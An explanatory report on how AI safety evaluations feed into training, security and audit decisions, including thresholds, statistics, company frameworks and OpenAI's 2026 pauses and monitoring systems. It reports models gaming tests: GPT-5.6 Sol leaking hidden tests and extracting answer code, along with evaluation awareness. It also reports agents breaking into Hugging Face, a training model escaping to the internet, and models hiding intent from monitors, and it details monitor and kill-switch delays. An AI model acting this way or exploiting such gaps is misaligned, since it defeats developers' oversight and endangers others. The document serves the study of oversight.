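# Using AI safety evaluations in training, security and audits

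## What are safety evaluations, and where do their results count?

A safety evaluation is a planned test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or of the safeguards around it, that helps assess the risk of serious harm. Leading AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most capable general-purpose models to find out, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether a determined user could get round its refusals. Developers use the results to decide whether to continue training a model and how much security it needs, and outside auditors use them to check the developers' claims.

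Definitions of "serious harm" vary. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's May 2026 policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets a far lower threshold of a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

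A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next, and developers call these numbers the model weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that the model picks up patterns nobody coded by hand. Developers therefore cannot learn what a model can do by reading its code, and have to test it. Because the weights are stored numbers, anyone who copies them has the model.

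Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large collection of documents. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a task such as repairing a faulty program, a checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone. A test at the end of pre-training can therefore miss abilities that appear only later.

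Developers usually use a finished or nearly finished model inside the company first. In this internal deployment, staff use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, sometimes with access to sensitive systems. Developers then release the model to the public through an app, through an interface for other programmers, or by publishing its weights, which they can never recall. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) lists leaks, theft and internal deployment as ways an unreleased model could do damage. Shevlane and colleagues suggested testing models before internal use too, for instance for the ability to insert subtle vulnerabilities into a company's code.

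### Capability, alignment and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do. For example, testers give the model a set of practice computers with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into without help. Much of the work is elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability by giving it better instructions, software tools and extra training, and by using a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Some capability tests involve human volunteers. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes "uplift studies", in which one group attempts the steps of a laboratory protocol with a frontier model and a control group attempts them with web search only. The gap between the groups indicates how much danger the model adds.

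The Forum describes such testing as a search for the upper bound of a model's abilities. OpenAI, however, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave. Testers might instruct a model to finish a task without opening a certain folder, place a tempting shortcut in that folder, and watch what the model does. Shevlane and colleagues expected these tests to be the hardest to build, since developers need assurance across a huge range of situations. They pointed out that a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of how it would behave given a real chance to prevent the shutdown. The problem has since worsened. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, an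 ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

A safeguard evaluation tests whether protections such as refusals, monitoring or isolation work when someone tries to get past them. Testers might spend a week trying to trick a model into giving instructions it should refuse to give, and record how often they succeed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating the evaluation whenever the developer changes the safeguards, trains the model further or connects it to a new tool.

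No single one of these tests settles how dangerous a model is. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is badly aligned. Evidence about alignment and safeguards can then justify using such a model under controls, but that evidence applies only to a model the developer controls. A thief who has the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring, so a strong capability result raises a security question even when every safeguard test has gone well.

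### From result to action

Training, security and audit all depend on the same process. Someone compares a test result with a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a particular action is required. A named person or body decides what the comparison means, and the company then delays a training run, restricts access to the weights, adds a safeguard or proceeds as planned.

OpenAI's framework, for example, defines three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations a substantial boost, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model equipped with tools can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests, each with a preset performance level that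 may indicate the model has reached a new tier. A low score can help to rule out that a model has reached the tier, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI then considers further evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model and third-party evaluations, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". When it cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier, it has sometimes treated the model as having reached it.

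People decide whether to deploy a model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a note on its main internal policy for severe risks, has an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, review the evidence and recommend whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The policy leaves the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, according to excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

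Even a prompt decision by the right person is of little use if the test behind it measured the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world.

### One cyber result in three departments

Suppose a developer is partway through the RL stage of a new model. Every two weeks, its evaluation team gives the latest checkpoint hacking tools and runs it against 20 simulated company networks. The model succeeds on a network if it takes control of the main server unaided. Before the training run began, the company set a threshold of 5 successes. Its previous model succeeded on 2 networks. In the sixth week, the new checkpoint succeeds on 9. The evaluators repeat the test, read the logs to make sure the model did not exploit a fault in the simulation, and send the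 result to the chair of the safety committee, who has the authority to decide what to do.

The chair orders the training team to delay the next phase of the run, which is possible only because the result arrived while training was still under way. During the delay, the team investigates where the ability came from. Shevlane and colleagues list this as one option, along with changing the training data, tasks or methods, or settling for a smaller or weaker model. To make delays easier to bear, they advise developers to have other useful work ready for the idle computers and to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about release dates.

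The security team concludes from the same score of 9 out of 20 that the checkpoint on its servers has become worth stealing. The team cares about what a thief could get out of the model, so it wants the score of a version without refusals. It cuts the number of staff who can access the weights from 150 to 20 and requires two people to approve any copy. It also takes the test machines off the internet, because a model that can take over simulated networks might reach real ones from a badly isolated test. Shevlane and colleagues listed the model itself as a possible source of a security breach, alongside insiders and outside attackers.

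Three months later, an outside auditor checks whether both things happened. She asks for the dated document that set the threshold, the test logs, the chair's written decision, the activity records of the training computers and the list of people with access to the weights. She finds that the run stopped the day after the decision, but that eleven people who should have lost their access kept it for another three weeks. The company's public claim that it tightened security when the threshold was reached is therefore only partly true, and she can show this without running any tests herself.

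The case is more plausible than it once was. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might meet OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold.

### Origins of the approach

Before 2023, developers tested models for bias, toxic language and false statements, but few tests covered catastrophic risks. In May of that year, Shevlane and 20 co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and other research groups proposed adding such tests. Their central idea was that the results should inform decisions about training and deployment, transparency towards outsiders, and security. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) describes when the testing would happen. Before a large training run, the developer would test weaker models for early warnings. It would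 then test the new model during the run and before deployment, with outside researchers and auditors joining in before release, and continue testing once the model is in use.

In their 2023 paper, Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the plan. Testers may not anticipate how a model could cause harm, and a clean result can create false confidence. If developers train a model on the tests themselves, the scores become meaningless, a problem the paper compared to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues proposed keeping some evaluations held out, meaning private and away from training. They also noted that hardly any system of outside auditors existed yet.

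Companies soon began to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that link evaluation results to safeguards and decisions. METR dates the idea to its own work in 2023. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The UK government then published a survey of emerging practices for the first AI Safety Summit. It advised setting risk thresholds in advance, agreeing on the safeguards required at each, and preparing to pause if those safeguards were missing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR could compare twelve published policies.

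| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

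These counts record only whether a topic appears in a policy, so they hide large differences in strength. The eight policies that METR lists as having conditions for halting development include Microsoft's, which plainly commits to pausing when the company cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk, and NVIDIA's, which does little more than mention mechanisms to pause "when necessary". The last row also matters, because two companies, Magic and xAI, had capability thresholds but no commitment to full elicitation, and a developer that tests weakly can fail to notice that its model has crossed a threshold.

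The table is partly out of date, because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after METR had examined the earlier version. California now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept similar commitments. OpenAI (2026) presented its Frontier Governance Framework as an account of how its practices align with the California law and the EU code.

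### Tests that inform and gates that bind

Shevlane and colleagues wrote that risk assessments should "inform (or bind)" the important decisions, and it matters which one a company means. A test informs a decision when the decision-maker weighs its result with other evidence and remains free to go ahead. A gate binds the decision by allowing work to continue only if stated evidence meets a stated condition. In the invented case, the 9 successes out of 20 inform the decision if the chair may consider them and let training continue. They bind it if company policy stops the run at 5 successes until certain protections are in place, whatever the chair thinks.

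Published policies contain both gates and holistic judgment. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, allows deployment only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. OpenAI relies on holistic judgment, and its leadership may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also includes a gate. If a model reaches the highest capability level, Critical, development must halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

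The argument for binding gates is that people under commercial pressure find reasons to proceed. The UK government wanted thresholds concrete enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one, which would also let outsiders verify the answer. But it conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk, and it advised companies to consider wider evidence too. Both points seem right, because an auditor can check very little when a company relies only on its own discretion, but a numerical gate based on a poor test could let a dangerous model through.

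How firmly a gate binds a developer also depends on how freely the developer can change it. METR's index *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. California's law limits this freedom somewhat by requiring developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but developers still choose the thresholds.

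## How does a test result become a decision rule?

A decision rule can bind a developer only if it sets in advance which action follows from which result. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a fictional example in which a developer must protect a model's weights at security level 3, the middle of five grades, if the model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The protection is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. This rule includes a harm, a measurable proxy for it, a threshold and a required protection. A working rule also needs a safety margin, a minimum effort to draw out the model's abilities during testing, a timetable, a named decision-maker and an action to take if the protection is not ready.

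### The parts of a gate

The harm comes first, because the other parts depend on how much of it is acceptable. Campos and colleagues call this amount the risk tolerance and prefer to express it as probability times severity over a period of time. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues wrote that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance this way. They argued that regulators should ideally set tolerances through a democratic process.

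Nobody can safely measure the harm itself, so the developer needs a proxy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes several. The cheapest is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A closer proxy is to test for a bottleneck, meaning a skill whose absence currently stops attackers. If novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they lack laboratory skills, testers measure whether the model can supply those skills. The most direct and most expensive option is to simulate a long stretch of the attack from start to finish. Bottleneck tests mislead if experts have picked the wrong bottleneck. They also usually cover one model at a time, although an attacker could take ideas from one model and practical details from another.

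The threshold turns the proxy into a yes-or-no question. For biological weapons, developers can use human experts as a reference, assuming that a novice who works with the model and still performs far below expert level poses little extra danger. Campos and colleagues would rather derive the threshold from a model of the risk. For instance, they suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. The risk tolerance and the capability threshold then determine how strong the protections must be. They concede that such calculations remain difficult with current methods.

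How hard testers must try depends on the attacker the developer has in mind. A well-equipped thief can retrain a stolen copy, while an ordinary user has to rely on common tools and tricks. When to test depends on the harm. Misuse by amateurs becomes a serious concern only when many people can use the model, so a developer can test for it shortly before release. A model that can act on its own, deceive its testers or attract skilled thieves may be dangerous during training, so developers have to test for these risks earlier. Campos and colleagues would schedule tests both by the computing power used in training and by the calendar, because better prompts and tools can improve a model after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

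According to the Forum, developers may separate the people who run the tests from the person who makes the go or no-go decision, which shields the testers from project pressure. The decision-maker also formally accepts whatever risk remains. If the protections fall short, Campos and colleagues would have developers pause development until the protections reach the required strength. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic originally made a similar commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

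The developer in the invented hacking case could write out its whole gate like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm feared | Attackers use the model to cause $500 million in damage |
| Proxy | Number of simulated company networks, out of 20, that the model takes over unaided |
| Threshold | 5 networks |
| Safety margin | 2 networks, since the company expects real danger at about 7 |
| Elicitation effort | Hacking tools, no refusals, and as many attempts as a criminal group could afford |
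| Timing | Every two weeks during RL, and again before internal use |
| Decision-maker | Chair of the safety committee |
| Action on failure | Training waits until the company has restricted access to the weights and taken the test machines off the internet |

### Burden of proof

Suppose the model takes over 3 of the 20 networks, which is below the threshold. Twenty networks are a small sample, however. If they were randomly selected from company networks, a model that could take over 25% of all such networks would still take over 3 or fewer of the 20 about 23% of the time. Whether training may continue then depends on who has the burden of proof and what they must prove.

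One possible rule stops work only when the evidence shows danger, which puts the burden of proof on the evaluators. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, they would need at least 9 successes, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 25% scores that high only about 4% of the time. The opposite rule stops work unless the evidence rules danger out, which puts the burden on the developer. The developer would need a score of 0 or 1, because a model at exactly 25% scores that low only about 2% of the time. At any score from 2 to 8, the first rule lets work continue and the second stops it. Simply stopping at 5 falls between the two rules and would let a model at exactly 25% continue about 41% of the time.

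The choice of rule also affects a developer's incentive to test carefully. If evaluators must prove that a model is dangerous, a small or careless test makes it easier to proceed. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to pay for a large, careful test, because an inconclusive result means delay. For this reason, it is better to require proof of safety, although doing so will sometimes hold up a harmless model.

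In practice, a wide range of test results has been inconclusive. Anthropic's announcement of its rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. The company's models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, and those results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. In cases like this, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

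The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put the burden of proof on the company by allowing deployment with standard safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, the model will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This also puts the burden of proof on developers, but Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendation alone. The policy does not specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

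OpenAI applied the cautious standard in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. In November 2026, it proposed shared industry standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a set capability threshold, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

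Once a model clearly has the dangerous ability, capability tests can no longer meet the cautious standard, so the developer needs evidence about alignment and safeguards instead. Campos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a method that gives strong guarantees of this kind for large language models.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Evidence about protections often consists of many trials without a failure. Suppose testers make 300 separate attempts to get forbidden instructions out of a model, and it refuses every time. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

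p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. (For large numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.) The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show it. A 1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 failures over a million uses. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

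Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the very low failure rates that aviation demands. Aviation and nuclear engineers also use event trees and fault trees, which break an accident into steps, to estimate the probability of each step. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to apply similar methods.

The formula also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers learn little more from three hundred rewordings of one request than from a single request. A determined attacker keeps changing the request until something works, so the failure rate on a random sample of requests may be a poor estimate of the attacker's chance of success.

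Repeated testing makes a bad model more likely to pass. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time and the company requires 100 trials without a failure. The model passes with probability 0.98^100, or about 13.3%. Now suppose the company tests five checkpoints, each with the same 2% failure rate and a fresh set of trials, and releases any checkpoint that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.867^5, or about 51%. This is true even if the company runs every test honestly, and a checkpoint that passes is no safer than the others because all five have the same failure rate.

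Longer tests reduce this problem. With 149 trials, a single model that fails 2% of trials has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. If the developer tests five such checkpoints, each needs 227 trials to keep the chance of any pass below 5%. An auditor who sees only the successful test cannot tell which calculation applies, so she needs a record of every attempt. Using the same 100 requests in every test would remove some of the luck, but the test loses its value if the developer trains the model on them.

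Some developers preregister their evaluations, which means they write down their method, scoring rules and statistical plan before they begin. This makes it harder to adjust the criteria after seeing the results. One drawback, the Forum points out, is that testers often discover the flaws in a new evaluation only while running it.

### The safety margin

A developer that tests a model at intervals has to allow for how much the model could improve between tests. Suppose capability on some measure doubles every four months and the developer tests every two months. Between tests, capability can grow by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4. To catch the model before it becomes dangerous, the developer must set the threshold at 1/1.4, or about 70%, of the danger level. If the danger level is the ability to complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the developer has to act when the model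 can complete 28-hour tasks.

The slower the response, the larger the margin needed between the threshold and the danger level. If training continues for two months while the company builds its safeguards, capability can double before they are ready, so the threshold has to be half the danger level, or 20 hours. If training stops as soon as the threshold is reached, the threshold doesn't need to allow for this growth.

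Faster progress has the same effect. Anthropic's version 3.4 contains a threshold for automated AI research that a model can reach in two ways. One is for AI capabilities to advance at twice their earlier rate, with automation plausibly causing much of the increase. If the measure in the example began to double every two months, the old 70% threshold would be too high, and the company would need to lower it to 50% or test every month.

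This arithmetic works only for a measure that can keep growing, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. A score out of 20 cannot keep doubling, so the two-network margin in the hacking case is a matter of judgement. The Forum also recommends leaving a margin for later improvements in elicitation, or treating a test result as valid for a limited time.

### What the numbers leave out

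Confidence limits account for chance, but they do not correct for a poor test. If testers bring out only half of a model's ability, more trials will give them a more precise estimate of that half. Testers have to work out whether each failure comes from a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a real limit of the model, which takes time that outsiders often lack. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, reduced the scope of its assessment of Astra and received four working days, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

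Test results can also overstate or understate real danger. Hacking exercises cover only some of what a real cyberattack involves, so success in them may not carry over. Laboratory uplift studies may overstate the danger because they give participants a workplace, materials and a clear goal, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. But a study with few participants may miss a real effect, so the Forum advises caution about negative results.

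Any test with a maximum score can saturate. Once the best models score close to the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish between them or show how far they are from a danger level. OpenAI's November proposal would base thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and developers can track it continuously during training. But InfoCom, citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore miss much of what a model gains after pre-training.

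Evaluation awareness also undermines the statistics. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will pass 3 million trials as easily as 300, so the calculated failure rate will describe only its behaviour under test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, was more optimistic about current models, telling NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that they do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

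### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into several of these problems in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI gave METR a version without guardrails and access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

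The difficulty was cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

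| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Under the invented 28-hour threshold, the model would pass on the lowest estimate and fail on the other two. A rule requiring the developer to rule out danger would stop the model even on the lowest estimate, because that estimate's confidence interval reaches 40 hours.

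Each way of scoring a cheated task has a weakness. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly. When METR left out cheated attempts, it lost all its data on several long tasks, and long tasks are especially informative about a strong model.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the model below even the lower High threshold in that category. Both conclusions may be correct, but METR based its own on indirect evidence, namely the long-term trend in AI capabilities and scores that OpenAI supplied for other benchmarks.

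METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly, because testers who catch obvious misbehaviour are more likely to catch worse tendencies too. A future model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A gate that only counts detected incidents would let such a model through.

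METR already had a standard scoring method and still did not trust the result, so fixing the method in advance would not have been enough. A gate therefore also needs an instruction for when a test produces no usable measurement. If the developer must rule out danger, work should wait for better evidence, but if evaluators must prove danger, work can continue after a failed measurement.

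## How do evaluation results stop a training run or hold back a finished model?

A developer can pause work at five points: before a training run starts, at checkpoints during the run, when a live monitor raises an alarm, before staff start using the model, and before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that a model might sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers while the company was training it or using it internally.

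OpenAI offers the fullest record of such decisions because it repeatedly stopped or held back work in 2026. Incidents and failures in use prompted it to act at least as often as planned evaluations did.

| Time in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What prompted it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures seen in internal use | New evaluations and alignment work |
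| Announced 18 August | RL on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | A break-in by its own agents, and early evidence about Astra | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | The same | Evidence from smaller runs, new requirements |
| From 7 August | Astra work in environments below a stricter security standard | Evaluations of Astra's hacking ability | Upgrades, one workload at a time |
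| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Training without internet access |
| From late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Still held back in mid-November |

### Before a run starts

Before a training run starts, there is no new model to test, so the evidence has to come from earlier models, smaller runs and checks on the new model's training environment.

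In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had since paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, engineers strengthened the training environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended monitoring to more of the company's work. The pause was partial, and Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products were continuing.

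OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs and evaluations to study how its models behaved, check its protections and collect more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Neither announcement gives a result that the smaller runs had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether the large run met a fixed condition or whether managers judged the evidence sufficient.

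Small runs are probably the best evidence a developer can get at this stage, but they support only a weak conclusion about a large run. Suppose a developer watches 30,000 practice attempts in small runs and never sees the model try to leave its test environment. By the formula for clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.01%. At that rate, the model would try to leave 1,000 times in a large run with 10 million practice attempts. This estimate also assumes that the more capable model behaves like the weaker one, even though a developer starts a large run because it hopes to get new abilities.

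OpenAI said the stricter standards had also brought great cost and delays to its research. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the cost of any delay.

### At checkpoints

Once training is under way, the developer can test the model itself. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, so it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's record of an evaluation result triggering an action the company had specified in advance.

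After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped its research systems from running frontier models on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided for each job whether it could safely continue. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new standard, but many jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to upgraded environments. Safety and alignment work moved first, which makes sense because it can provide the evidence needed to resume other work.

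A checkpoint can also help test its own containment. According to the summary in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend having checkpoints from a current run attack the training environment, after an analysis of whether that is safe. The engineers then close any gaps the checkpoints find. Repeating this during a run matters because an environment that contained a checkpoint in week two may not contain a stronger one in week ten. By November, OpenAI was continuously using teams of its strongest models to look for routes to the live internet and ways to contact agents they should be isolated from.

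Checkpoint tests can also show that the other evidence is becoming less reliable. The guidelines advise developers to track evaluation awareness and to set thresholds that block further work. OpenAI also evaluates "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. If monitorability falls between two checkpoints, the developer has reason to stop even if the model's observed behaviour has improved.

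### Live monitoring

Scheduled tests cover a checkpoint every few days or weeks, while a live monitor tracks the model's behaviour during training. In August, OpenAI described a system with several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

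OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. This cautious rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue and gives staff a default action when an alarm comes at night.

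Even if everyone meets these targets, a model could remain active for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That is far better than in July, when the company did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). But an hour is still a long time for an agent that can take many actions a minute.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between jobs.

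The rule also depends on how many false alarms there are. Suppose monitors check a million attempts a day and wrongly raise the highest alarm on one in 100,000. Staff must then clear ten false alarms a day. If one attempt in ten million is truly dangerous, they will see a real case about once every ten days, after roughly 100 false ones. Staff used to false alarms may clear the real one too quickly, but a monitor with stricter criteria, which would raise fewer false alarms, might miss it.

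Earlier OpenAI research, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, found that reading a model's reasoning does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in August that a model's written reasoning does not always show its real motives. This is one reason for the investigators to examine the model's actions as well.

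On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, adds that a monitor caught the incident and that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The incident casts doubt on the isolation that OpenAI had announced in August, which was supposed to prevent a single breach from opening a way to the internet. The catch is some evidence that the monitor works, but one success does not show how many incidents a monitor misses.

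In November, OpenAI introduced a central off switch called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job has an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends its number to Control Room, which then blocks all further requests from that job. The block can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

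Where the switch sits matters more than how fast it works, because researchers constantly write and change their own jobs, and a shutdown command inside each job might be missing or faulty. All jobs have to pass through the software that runs the models, which is a much smaller body of code. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop producing output until it recovers. The Insider reports that this rule already covered frontier research in November and that OpenAI was about to extend it to other research. It also reports that the company continually checks whether anyone is running models outside the system.

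The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a monitor may have detected the problem well before then, and that a person or system still has to decide to intervene. If staff take half an hour to decide, a faster switch saves almost no time. The switch also leaves the rest of the job running, so any program the model has already started might keep running after the model stops. OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped, or the number of false alarms that led to a stop.

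### Safety cases for training

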